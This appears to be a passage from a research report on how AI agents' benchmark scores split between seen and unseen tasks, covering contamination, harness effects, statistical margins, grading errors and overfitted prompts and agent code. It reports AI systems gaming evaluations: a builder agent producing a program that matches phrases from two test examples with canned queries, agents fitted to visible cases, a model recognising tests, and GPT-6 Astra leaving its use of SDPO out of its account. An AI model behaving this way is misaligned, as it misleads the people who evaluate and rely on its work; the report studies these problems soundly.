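While Epoch AI was finishing the study, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by rebuilding part of SDPO. It did not mention SDPO in its account of the work, but it had searched the starting code for the name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several poor results. For the newer models, the task had become remembering and implementing a published method, so a chart of the scores by release date might wrongly suggest that models were getting better at inventing training methods.

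They still did not match the original result, so a seen task is not necessarily easy. Fable 5 also fell short of the original result when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. Comparing Fable 5 with and without the paper is a better way to measure the effect of exposure than comparing Sol with Astra, because the model's weights stay the same and only its access to the method changes.

### Three hard cases

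**A new bug in a well-known repository.** Suppose someone reports a fault in Django after a model's training has ended. The model hasn't seen the fix, so the bug counts as unseen by that criterion, but it counts as seen if the criterion is whether the model has seen the repository. This distinction matters for SWE-bench Verified because it draws on only twelve projects, and Brand and Denain found that nearly half of its tasks come from Django. A model might do well on new Django bugs and much worse on a private company's code.

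The evidence on how much a familiar repository helps is mixed. Liang and colleagues tested their models on 217 newer issues from the same twelve projects. When Claude 4 Opus rewrote missing functions, its overlap with the official code fell from 34.9% to 18.2%, not far above the 13.9% for outside projects. This suggests that it remembered particular fixes more than the projects in general. In the file-naming test, the study's text gives accuracies of 50% to 68% on the newer issues, which would suggest that knowing the project helps, but its chart shows 43% to 59%, little better than for outside projects. Most of these issues were newer than the original benchmark, but some may still have been in the models' training data.

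When Chen and colleagues used tasks from after the models' release, disguising the repositories did not lower the success rate, although the agents needed more effort. Familiar names may therefore reduce the effort an agent needs without affecting whether it succeeds, and the drop on SWE-bench Verified probably reflects exposure to those particular tasks. However, the newer tasks came from a different benchmark. If their projects were less famous, the disguise may also have hidden less that the models would have recognised.

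In *Slay the Spire*, a player fights through a randomly generated tower with a growing deck of cards. No two attempts are quite alike, so every game is unseen if each attempt counts as a separate task. But the rules and plenty of strategy advice are public, and a model could learn them from text without playing. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the game to winning over 90% of attempts at the basic difficulty. This is good evidence of skill in new situations under known rules, but much weaker evidence that a model could master a game whose rules it had to discover.

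Mastermind, an unseen game in the ORBIT experiment in the previous section, raises the same issue. The researchers kept it out of reinforcement learning, but the underlying model had probably read about it in pretraining. Their result still supports a claim about transfer from practised games to another game, because the model had any knowledge of the rules before reinforcement learning too. To show that the agent could learn an unknown game, they would need to test it on a game with invented rules.

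**A task that the model recognises as a test.** METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, defines *evaluation awareness* as an AI system detecting that it is in an evaluation. A model can do this without having seen the task before. An isolated computer with one broken program on it, or a question with a single, obscure answer, looks like a test to anyone who has read about tests. The task is then unseen by any criterion based on its content, even though the model recognises it as a test.

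Recognition may still change the score, for example by making the model more careful or leading it to look for the benchmark online. If it affects seen and unseen tasks equally, it largely cancels out of the gap, but both scores may differ from the agent's performance in ordinary use. If the model recognises mainly the famous tasks, which it is also most likely to have seen, the gap combines the effects of recognition and exposure. Recognition and exposure were both present when GPT-5.2 worked on the Django task with the unstated parameter. In the same passage of reasoning, it recalled `edit_only` and noted that "hidden tests will check new behavior".

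## Designing a fair comparison between seen and unseen tasks

If an agent scores 90% on an old test and 80% on a new one, it may have memorised part of the old test, the new tasks may be harder, or it may have had bad luck with the particular tasks in the new test. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues separated these causes for image classifiers in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), and the drop in an agent's score can be broken down the same way.

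### Three parts of a fall

Treat each test as a sample from a larger population of possible tasks, $D$ for the old test $S$ and $D'$ for the new test $S'$. Write $A_S$ and $A_{S'}$ for the system's scores on the two tests, and $A_D$ and $A_{D'}$ for the scores it would get on the whole populations. The fall from the old test to the new one is then

$$A_S - A_{S'} = \underbrace{(A_S - A_D)}_{\text{adaptation to the old test}} + \underbrace{(A_D - A_{D'})}_{\text{difference between populations}} + \underbrace{(A_{D'} - A_{S'})}_{\text{sampling error}}$$

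Recht and colleagues write the formula with error rates, which reverses the signs. The adaptation term covers everything that fits a system to the particular tasks in the old test, from repeated tuning to training on the answers. It also includes any luck in the choice of those tasks.

Suppose the agent that scores 90% on seen tasks and 80% on unseen tasks would score 86% on the old population and 81% on the new one. Its 10-point fall consists of 4 points of adaptation, 5 points of extra difficulty and 1 point of bad luck. An agent with no adaptation could show the same fall if the new population were 9 points harder and its luck were the same. Researchers observe only the 90% and the 80%, so they need other evidence to divide the fall among these causes.

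Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs that researchers had competed on for years. They used the same sources and steps as the original creators. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The new ImageNet test had 10,000 images, which kept sampling error to about 1 point, so chance could not explain the fall there.

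The newest and most accurate models lost the least accuracy on the new tests, but they should have lost the most if years of tuning on the old tests had caused the drop. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably harder, although they could not rule out a form of adaptation that lowered every model's accuracy by about the same amount.

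*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* also shows that changing only the rule for selecting images can move average accuracy by about 14 points. The researchers built three correctly labelled tests from a single pool of candidates, selecting images by the share of crowdworkers who had picked each one as showing a given object. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test when the new images matched the original images' selection rates, 3.2 points lower when at least 70% of workers had to have picked each image, and 2.1 points higher when the researchers used the images picked most often.

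### Where unseen tasks come from

Each way of obtaining unseen tasks deals with some routes of exposure and leaves others open.

| Source of tasks | What it controls | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Dated after the model's training | Training on the task or its solution | Changes in difficulty over time, familiar code, later models |
| Private | Copies on the public web | Leaks during testing, a different kind of material |
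| Written from scratch | Memory of an existing solution | The writers' choice of difficulty, familiar code |
| Procedurally generated | Memory of particular instances | Training on the same generator or on imitations of it |

*SWE-rebench* (2025) takes the first approach. An automated pipeline collects new bug reports from GitHub, and the benchmark's developers test every model themselves with the same simple harness and prompts, and with a context length of 128,000 tokens where the model supports it. This keeps differences between harnesses from being mistaken for differences between models. The difficulty of the bugs can still vary from month to month, so a fall in a model's score at its training cutoff could still come from harder bugs.

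DeepSWE consists of tasks that people wrote from scratch for real repositories. In one, the agent must let users of the ABS programming language add a step size when they select part of an array. A model can't have memorised an earlier fix, because none exists, though it may know the repository. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis has replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its indices, and that in mid-2026 GPT-5.5 led with 70%. DeepSWE's solutions need about 5.5 times as many lines of code as SWE-Bench Pro's, and its prompts are shorter. These differences could also affect scores, so a lower score on DeepSWE would be weak evidence that a model had seen SWE-Bench Pro's tasks before.

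Procedural generation controls difficulty most tightly. CoinRun's training and test levels come from one generator, which makes the population term in the formula zero. Its weakness is that a developer can train a model on a huge number of similar tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes how a developer could have a model invent millions of tasks in a benchmark's style, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. Almost any new instance would then resemble something the model had practised. The foundation believes this has happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks of grid puzzles. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's colour code, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta, although the prompt did not mention the code or the benchmark.

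A task that an agent has not seen before can still include its answer in the files the agent can read. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a scientific model, modified SWE-Bench Pro's official test set-up so that agents could not read the reference solutions in the repository's change history.

The standard example of a matched replacement is GSM1k, a collection of grade-school arithmetic word problems that people wrote without help from language models. It was designed to match GSM8K, a public collection that had become a routine test for language models and had spread across the web. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k and tested the same models on both collections. The researchers first checked that the two were similar in how many problems people could solve, how many steps the solutions took and how large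 the answers were.

Some families of models did clearly worse on the new problems, while the strongest models showed little sign of a drop. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text also tended to drop further, which is consistent with exposure being part of the cause. However, the researchers could match the two sets of problems only on the features they measured, so the sets may still have differed in difficulty. Recht and colleagues also matched their images on a measured feature, and accuracy still fell by nearly 12 points. The strongest models' results suggest that the new problems were not much harder, because much harder problems should have lowered their scores too, unless they had ability to spare.

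### Public and private games in ARC-AGI-3

The seen and unseen tasks in ARC-AGI-3 are not designed to match. The benchmark consists of small puzzle games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The agent gets no instructions and has to experiment to find out what its moves do and how to win.

The foundation divides the games into three sets. It published 25 as a demonstration. It uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models, with a small risk of leaks because the games are sent to the developers' servers. It keeps another 55 fully private for its competition. The private games are deliberately harder, for people as well as for AI, and mostly rely on mechanics that the public ones lack.

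The official leaderboard excludes scores on the public games because anyone who has seen them can build the answers into a harness. To demonstrate this, the foundation released a harness that replays human moves and scores 100% on the public set.

If people need $h$ moves to finish a level and the agent needs $a$, the agent scores $(h/a)^2$ for that level, up to a cap slightly above the human standard. An agent that takes 100 moves where people take 10 scores 1%.

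Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the benchmark's public games and 7.78% on its semi-private games with the official harness. Their own harness, which makes the model write each game's rules as a program and test them, raised the public score to 95.35%. Subtracting the official semi-private score from that figure gives a gap of 88 points, but the two scores come from different harnesses. With the official harness on both sets, the gap is 5.6 points, and some or all of that must come from the semi-private games being harder.

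Scores on the public ARC-AGI-3 games no longer separate strong agents. Agno's *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* describes an agent built on GPT-5.6 that won all 183 public levels with a perfect score. A second agent, built on the weaker Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 96.42% after learning from manuals that the first had written, so the games were certainly seen tasks for that agent. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) warns that such results show saturation only on the public games. Its experiments hid the games' names from the models, but GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were both released after the games and could still have recognised them from how they look and behave.

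Scores on the semi-private games have since reached the maximum too, with one kind of harness. The "standard" harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves, whereas a "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The table's results for the two later models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and the rest come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

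| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score with the standard harness, 81.2%. In the competition, where entries must run offline, the winning team scored 72.56%.

With a provider adapter, the best agents now do as well on the semi-private games as any agent has done on the public ones, so there is no gap to attribute to exposure. This is strong evidence that they can work out unfamiliar games, but it doesn't show how much practice on similar games helped them, since such practice would raise scores on both sets. Changing the harness also changes the score by 30 to 48 points, far more than the 5.6-point gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's public and semi-private scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*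 (2026) had already traced GPT-5.6 Sol's low results largely to the same two features, retained reasoning and condensed histories. Anyone comparing seen with unseen games therefore has to use the same harness for both.

### Public and private code in SWE-Bench Pro

The launch of SWE-Bench Pro in 2025 produced a comparison that is harder to interpret. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, divide its 1,865 coding tasks into 731 public ones from 11 open-source repositories, 276 commercial ones from 18 private repositories that belonged to startups, and 858 held-out ones from another 12 repositories. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), the launch announcement, gives these success rates:

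| Model | Public code | Commercial code | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23.1% | 14.9% | 8.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 points |

Scale AI describes the commercial tasks as harder and also presents the fall in performance as a measure of generalisation to unseen code. Both explanations are plausible, but the figures don't show how much each contributes to the fall.

The benchmark's design gives reason to doubt that unfamiliarity explains the whole fall. Deng and colleagues chose public repositories with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms, because they expected AI developers to leave such code out of their training data. If developers did leave it out, the models had seen neither the public nor the commercial code, and the fall reflects difficulty or chance. Exposure can explain part of the fall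 only to the extent that developers trained on the public code anyway. OpenAI's later audit found a few mild cases of contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, which suggests that the licences did not keep all of the code out of training data.

Small differences in how tasks are prepared change their difficulty. Human writers added a list of requirements to each task and, where necessary, the names of the functions that the tests would call. When Deng and colleagues removed these additions from the public tasks, GPT-5's success rate fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. If the writers specified the commercial tasks even slightly less completely, that could explain much of the fall at launch. The mix of repositories also matters, because every model failed more than 90% of the tasks from some repositories, while certain models solved over half the tasks from others.

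Different spending limits can also distort the comparison. In a later version of the paper, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort solves 41.8% of the public tasks, but 25.9% with a limit of $2 per task. It scores 15.7% on the commercial tasks, so the drop is about 26 points or 10, depending on which public score is used. The 10-point drop is more likely to be the like-for-like figure, because the launch announcement compared commercial scores with public scores from runs under the limit.

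These models are now old. Ganhotra reported that the best public score had reached 80.3% eight months after the launch, whereas the highest commercial score in the paper is Opus 4.1's 17.8%. The 62-point difference compares models from different generations, so it is not a generalisation gap. Measuring the current gap requires one model's results on both of Scale AI's leaderboards, with the same harness and budget. OpenAI estimates that 30% of the public tasks are broken, which would complicate even that comparison unless the commercial tasks have a similar share of faults.

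### Subtracting a reference group's fall

A *reference group* can separate difficulty from exposure. It consists of people or models that had no access to the old tasks before the test, so any fall in their scores has to come from difficulty or chance. Write $R$ for the reference group's score:

$$\text{effect of exposure} \approx (A_{\text{seen}} - A_{\text{unseen}}) - (R_{\text{seen}} - R_{\text{unseen}})$$

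For example, an agent might score 90% on public bugs and 78% on private ones, while engineers who know neither codebase score 85% and 77%. The agent's score drops by 12 points and the engineers' by 8, which leaves a difference of 4 points to attribute to exposure. SWE-Bench Pro has no such human scores. Testing a small group of engineers on a random selection of its public and commercial tasks would make its launch figures much more informative.

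ARC-AGI-3 scores each level against the number of moves people need to finish it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation originally took this number from the second-best player. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make that number impossible to match, so the foundation switched to a player near the middle of those who finished. Scoring against human players adjusts for levels that take people more moves, but not for levels at which more people give up, because only players who finish a level count towards its standard.

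Human performance can also be a poor guide to how difficult a task is for a model. Recht and colleagues tested people on CIFAR-10 and found that their accuracy was about the same on the original images as on the new images that were hardest for the models. Since people showed almost no drop, subtracting their drop from the models' would attribute nearly all of the models' drop to exposure, although the comparison across models suggested that the new images were harder for them.

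A model trained before the old test appeared is more likely to share the newer system's difficulties. However, it is usually weaker, and the same increase in difficulty costs a weak system and a strong one different numbers of points. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which each system has a skill $s$ and each test has an average difficulty $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$:

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

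Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a proportion between 0 and 1. If the new test lowers the number in brackets by 0.5, a score of 50% falls to 31%, a loss of 19 points. A score of 95% falls to 87%, and a score of 5% falls to less than 2%.

On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-4o, an older model, solved 4.9% of the public tasks and 3.6% of the commercial ones. The same increase in difficulty, measured on this scale, would lower GPT-5's score from 23.1% by about 4 points. That would leave only about 4 points of GPT-5's 8.2-point fall to attribute to exposure, whereas subtracting GPT-4o's 1.3-point fall directly would leave almost 7. This is a rough illustration, because GPT-4o solved only about ten commercial tasks and may itself have trained on some of the public repositories.

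A range of models makes a better reference than a single model. Recht and colleagues could predict from the pattern across all their classifiers that a model scoring 80% on the original ImageNet test would score about 69% on the new one. If such a model scored only 60%, it would have lost about 9 points more than others of similar ability, and exposure to the original test would be a plausible explanation. For tasks sorted by date, a newer model can serve as the reference if its training data covers both the earlier and the later tasks, because its exposure to the two groups should be similar.

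### How precise the gap is

With a limited number of tasks, chance alone can create or hide a gap. If an agent has success rates $p_1$ on $n_1$ seen tasks and $p_2$ on $n_2$ unseen ones, and the tasks are independent, the 95% interval for the gap is approximately

$$(p_1 - p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

If an agent solves 80% of 500 seen tasks and 70% of 100 unseen ones, the estimated gap is 10 points. Its standard error is $\sqrt{0.00032 + 0.0021} = 0.049$, or 4.9 points, which gives a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 19.6 points. The data are therefore compatible with almost no gap and with one almost twice as large as the estimate.

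The smaller set causes most of the uncertainty. Doubling the seen tasks to 1,000 would narrow the margin only from 9.6 points to 9.3, while doubling the unseen tasks to 200 would narrow it to 7.3. With the original total of 600 tasks split evenly, the margin would be 6.9. New tasks are usually more expensive, so researchers often have too few unseen tasks.

For SWE-Bench Pro's launch figures, the formula gives an interval of about 3 to 13 points for GPT-5's fall and −0.5 to 10 points for Opus 4.1's, so Opus 4.1 may do no worse on the commercial tasks than on the public ones. These intervals are probably too narrow, because tasks from one repository tend to be easy or hard together. If success rates varied between repositories with a standard deviation of 12 points, the choice of 11 public and 18 commercial repositories alone would give a margin of error of about 9 points, which is larger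 than either fall.

Ranking agents can require far fewer tasks than measuring the gap between their performance on seen and unseen tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* drew random subsets of 15 tasks from each of several benchmarks and found that the models' rankings on these subsets had an average correlation of 0.93 with their rankings on all the tasks. But a success rate of 70% on 15 tasks has a margin of error of about 23 points, which may be too wide to show how much a model loses on unseen tasks.

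**Repeated runs** reduce one source of uncertainty. Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent may fix a bug on one attempt and fail on the next. If an agent had a 70% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, running every task five times would cut the margin of error on its score from 9 points to 4. If it instead always solved 70 of the tasks and never solved the other 30, the extra runs would add no information, because the only uncertainty would be about which tasks the researchers chose. Real agents fall between these two cases, so counting 500 runs of 100 tasks as 500 independent tasks makes the gap look more certain than it is.

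**Paired variants** remove some of the differences between tasks. Each seen task gets an unseen partner of the same kind, and researchers compare the two results within each pair. Suppose that in 100 pairs the agent solves both tasks 65 times, only the seen task 15 times, only the unseen task 5 times and neither 15 times. The scores are again 80% and 70%. If the results are treated as two unrelated sets of 100, the 10-point gap has a margin of error of 11.9 points, so the interval includes zero. Analysing them as pairs reduces the margin to 8.5 points, which is enough to exclude zero. However, if every new variant is slightly harder than its original, this more precise estimate still includes the extra difficulty.

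### When the scoring is wrong

More tasks and more runs cannot correct a faulty scoring program. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) compared the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified. Their scores were within 3.6 points of one another, and none of the 45 pairs differed significantly, even though both agents in each pair were compared on the same tasks. The comparison could reliably detect differences of about 6 points.

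Scoring errors were larger than the gaps between agents adjacent in the ranking, which were typically only 0.2 to 0.4 points. Stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing solutions (range across agents: 10.8% to 23.2%). Correcting the scores reversed 8 of the 18 adjacent pairs that had not been exactly tied, but deleting the same number of passes at random reversed about as many, so the order within these pairs was mostly noise. The correction mattered more for the broader ranking, where it cut the group statistically tied with the leader from 23 agents to 5.

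Grading errors can produce a false generalisation gap. An agent that scores 78% on SWE-bench Verified and has the median rate of rejected solutions would score about 64% under the stricter tests, although neither the tasks nor the agent had changed. If researchers grade the seen tasks with the original tests and the unseen tasks with stricter ones, that 14-point difference will look like a failure to generalise. Tests that wrongly reject correct solutions to unseen tasks also widen the gap. Researchers can check for both kinds of error by having people review random samples of passes and failures from the seen and unseen sets.

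Pass/fail scoring can also hide a real gap. Dong and colleagues studied ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests with no fixed upper limit on solution quality. The contest scores separated the ten best models into three distinguishable groups. When a run only had to match the median human contestant to pass, five models passed 39 of the 40 contests and all ten were statistically tied. Similarly, an agent could pass every seen and unseen task, giving a measured gap of zero, even if its solutions to the seen tasks were much better.

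Dong and colleagues recommend *graded credit*, a score that keeps rising after a solution reaches the human or expert standard. Their reruns of tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, showed why it is needed. One task required a faster program for portfolio calculations. Every run by three leading models passed, but Claude Opus 5's typical solution was 10.9 times as fast as the starting program, while the other two models' typical solutions were 1.3 times as fast.

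This remedy has limits. Only 18 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks measure such a quantity, and Dong and colleagues found none in a sample of 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where the program either has the bug or does not. Giving credit for exceeding the standard also helped little on benchmarks where few agents reached it. On MLE-bench, which uses data-science competitions, the ordinary pass/fail score separated the leading agents better than the graded score.

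## Prompts and agent code tuned on a set of tasks

An agent can overfit even if nobody changes its model's weights, because its harness can store details of particular tasks. In an extreme case, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, asked a language model, Qwen3.6, to build an agent that answers business questions from databases, and gave it two example requests for testing the agent. Over ten rounds of feedback, the agent's average score on the examples rose from 38 to 99 out of 100 before finishing at 96. The finished agent was a 2,073-line program that looked for phrases from the two examples and ran database queries written for them, without ever calling a language model. It failed on all six new requests, stopping on five of them after a hundredth of a second with the message "Unknown case type: None".

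Tuning usually affects a harness in subtler ways. For example, the harness may end up with an instruction that happens to suit the tuning tasks, or a prompt that scored higher than the alternatives because of a few lucky answers.

### The tuning loop

Developers used to tune harnesses mostly by hand, but programs can now do it too. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, describe the usual loop:

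1. Run the agent with its current harness on a search set, and save the scores and the record of each attempt.
2. Give these to a language model, which looks for the causes of the failures and proposes a changed harness.
3. Run the agent with the changed harness and score it.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out, then keep the harness with the best score.

Prompt optimisers follow much the same steps but change only the text of the prompt.

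Some loops use separate tasks for finding faults and for choosing the best version. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) lets the tuning model read full records of attempts at "development" tasks, but shows it only an average score on "validation" tasks. Both groups belong to the search set, because both influence the final harness. The researchers score the one harness the tuning model submits on a separate group of test tasks, which the model cannot access.

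If $\hat h$ is the harness that the loop keeps, the generalisation gap is

$$\text{gap}(\hat h) = S_{\text{search}}(\hat h) - S_{\text{held-out}}(\hat h)$$

Subtracting the gap that the starting harness $h_0$ already had corrects for differences in difficulty, as an untrained model's scores do for a trained one. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, call the result the *overstatement* of the gain:

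$$\text{overstatement} = \text{gap}(\hat h) - \text{gap}(h_0)$$

Suppose tuning raises an agent's score from 60% to 80% on the search set and from 55% to 62% on held-out tasks. The gap between the two scores is 18 points after tuning, but it was already 5 points before. The gain on the search set therefore overstates the gain on held-out tasks by 13 points.

### Why the winner's score is too high

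Suppose 16 prompts are equally good, each solving 70% of tasks in the long run. A search loop tests each prompt on 16 tasks and keeps the one with the best score. An average prompt solves about 11 of the 16, but some do better by luck. If each prompt's luck is independent of the others', the best one solves 14.2 tasks on average, or 89%. On new tasks it solves 70%, like the others. The gap is 19 points, although no prompt contains any information about the tasks used in the search.

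This is *selection bias*, also known as the winner's curse. Testing each prompt on more tasks reduces it. With 256 tasks, the best of the 16 prompts would score about 75%, a gap of 5 points.

Real candidates are not all equally good, and the bias is smaller when they differ more. Let $e$ be the typical size of the random error in one candidate's score, $s$ the spread of the candidates' true scores, and $\kappa_K$ the average value of the largest of $K$ draws from a standard bell curve (1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16). Hu and Tang's formula for the winner's expected overstatement can be written as

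$$\text{bias} = \kappa_K\,\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}$$

In the example, $s$ is zero and $e$ is 11.5 points, so the formula gives 20 points. The exact figure is slightly lower because no prompt can score above 100%. If the prompts' true scores also had a spread of 11.5 points, the bias would fall to about 14 points, and the winner's true score would be about 14 points above the average prompt's.

The formula assumes that the loop draws fresh tasks for each choice, but most loops reuse the same ones. Hu and Tang therefore measured the effect in complete runs. In each round, a small Qwen model wrote four new versions of an instruction, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version. The researchers also scored the results on 600 held-out items. When the loop used 16 search items, its final search score was 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy. With 256 items, the difference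 was 1 to 5 points.

In one of these experiments, the model sorted bank customers' messages into 77 categories, a task called Banking77. With 16 search items, its score on those items rose steadily, by 12.5 points in total, but its held-out accuracy ended 0.6 points below where it started.

### Measured gaps for optimised prompts

GEPA is a widely used prompt optimiser. A language model reads failed attempts and rewrites the instructions, and GEPA returns the version with the best validation score. The paper that introduced it, *GEPA* (2025), suggests that instructions written this way can generalise better than the worked examples that earlier optimisers put in prompts. The paper plots generalisation gaps as test score minus best validation score, so their sign is the opposite of the one used here.

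Hu and Tang tested GEPA on Banking77, TREC (sorting questions by the kind of answer they need) and GSM8K (arithmetic problems). The table gives average gains in percentage points.

| Starting prompt | Task | Validation items | Gain on validation items | Gain on held-out items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | TREC | 16 | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Basic | Banking77 | 16 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| Basic | GSM8K | 16 | 6.2 | −0.9 |
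| Already optimised | TREC | 16 | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| Already optimised | Banking77 | 16 | 25.0 | 4.1 |
| Already optimised | TREC | 256 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Already optimised | Banking77 | 256 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

With 16 validation items, GEPA's apparent gains were at least twice the real ones. The overestimate was largest when the starting prompt was already good. Few changes can improve such a prompt much, so the search mostly finds versions that score well by chance. This problem does not affect GEPA's published results, which use separate test sets.

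A large gap also did not mean that the tuned prompt was worse. In longer runs from the basic prompt on TREC, GEPA's held-out gain was 18.5 points with 16 validation items and 19.0 with 256, even though the validation score was badly inflated with the smaller set. Testing each prompt on fewer items let GEPA try about 90 prompts instead of 9, and the wider search seems to have made up for the noisier validation scores.

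Gaps measured on small sets are imprecise. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), an optimiser chose its winner on 24 validation tasks, using a judge whose scores varied between runs. The paper treats the difference between validation and held-out scores as a warning sign of overfitting, not a reliable measurement of it.

### AgentSWE: two visible cases and six hidden ones

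The benchmark that produced the 2,073-line database program also contains some of the largest gaps measured for agent code. Each of its ten "Creation" tasks gives a coding agent, the *builder*, two visible cases and a written requirement for a new agent. The builder starts with an empty folder and can submit up to ten times. After each submission, it receives scores on the visible cases and a summary of what went wrong. The researchers then freeze the finished agent and run it on six hidden cases. A language model marks each result out of 100 using criteria drawn from the requirement. A case scores zero if the agent crashes, runs out of time or delivers nothing readable.

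Wang, Qian and colleagues define the *fidelity* of a finished agent $\hat a$ as

$$F(\hat a) = V(\hat a)\cdot \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\,[\mu(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ is a case, $y$ is what the agent does with it, and $\mu$ is the mark, from 0 to 1. $V$ is 1 if the agent meets basic conditions, such as starting up and producing readable files, and 0 otherwise. The gap is $F_D - F_{\bar D}$, where $D$ is the set of visible cases and $\bar D$ is the set of hidden ones.

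Five models made 50 Creation runs, and the finished agents averaged 11.2 out of 100 on the hidden cases. Eleven runs scored at least 90 on the visible cases at the end of development. The agents from those runs averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases, a gap of more than 80 points.

Picking the runs with the highest visible scores exaggerates the gap, for the same reason that picking the best prompt does. A follow-up experiment gives a fairer average because it includes every run. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash built agents for all ten tasks, with 2.5 times as long to complete each case. Its agents averaged 70.3 on the visible cases at the last check and 31.5 on the hidden ones, a gap of 39 points.

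In the main experiment, 157 of the 270 attempts at hidden cases failed the basic checks, nearly all because the agent stopped with an error or ran out of time. Reviewing the agents' source code did not reveal which ones would work. Excluding Qwen3.6, which wrote the weakest code, agents that scored zero on the hidden cases averaged 44.2 in the review, and the others averaged 45.8.

The researchers varied the number of visible cases on two tasks, with three runs for each condition and the same four hidden cases throughout. Two visible cases were much better than none, but there is no sign that four were better than two.

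| Visible cases | Translating scientific PDFs | Making slides from documents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 34.3 | 33.5 |
| 4 | 33.2 | 15.2 |

The experiment is too small to show that extra cases do harm. The scores of the three PDF runs with four cases had a standard deviation of 29 points, so another three runs could easily have given a very different average.

### Overfitting or unfinished work

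AgentSWE's hidden cases are designed to test parts of the requirement that the visible cases leave out. For the PDF translator, one visible case requires a Chinese translation of a document with a scanned page and a landscape page. One hidden case requires a Japanese translation of a two-column paper in which a paragraph continues onto the next page. An agent may mishandle the split paragraph because its builder never implemented that part of the requirement, rather than because of overfitting.

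Suppose a requirement has ten clauses and the visible cases test three of them. Builder A implements those three clauses properly and stops. Builder B writes code that recognises the visible cases and returns prepared answers. Both score 100 on the visible cases.

| Hidden cases | Builder A | Builder B |
|---|---|---|
| New inputs for all ten clauses | 30 | 0 |
| New inputs for the three visible clauses | 100 | 0 |

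When the hidden cases cover all ten clauses, A has a gap of 70 points and B has one of 100. When they cover only the three visible clauses, A has no gap, because it left the work unfinished but did not overfit. B overfitted, so its gap is still 100 points.

Both are arguably failures to generalise, because A had the whole requirement and could have written its own tests for the other seven clauses, and the customer receives a poor agent either way. The total gap is the right measure of whether a builder is fit to do the job. Measuring how much the visible cases distorted the builder's work requires separate scores for the two kinds of hidden case, and AgentSWE does not report these.

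Its analysis of the builders' work suggests that both problems are common. In ten "Editing" tasks, the builder adds features to an existing product. Of the 33 runs that delivered anything, 13 contained code fitted to the visible cases, and 28 left some requested features missing, unused or incomplete.

AgentSWE's five "Optimization" tasks come closer to isolating overfitting. The builder improves a working agent using 10 to 50 visible tasks, and the hidden tasks come from the same pool. Over 25 runs, the chosen agents gained an average of 13.1 points on visible tasks and 1.8 on hidden ones. On PinchBench, a set of office tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote an agent that looked for keywords and followed special instructions for the kinds of task it had seen. That agent gained 59.4 points on the visible tasks and lost 15.1 on the hidden ones. The researchers found that agents had specialised in the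 visible kinds of task in 14 of the 25 runs. Selection bias also contributed to the gap, because in 19 runs the winning version led the runner-up by at most one visible task.

### Why a reused validation set often does little harm

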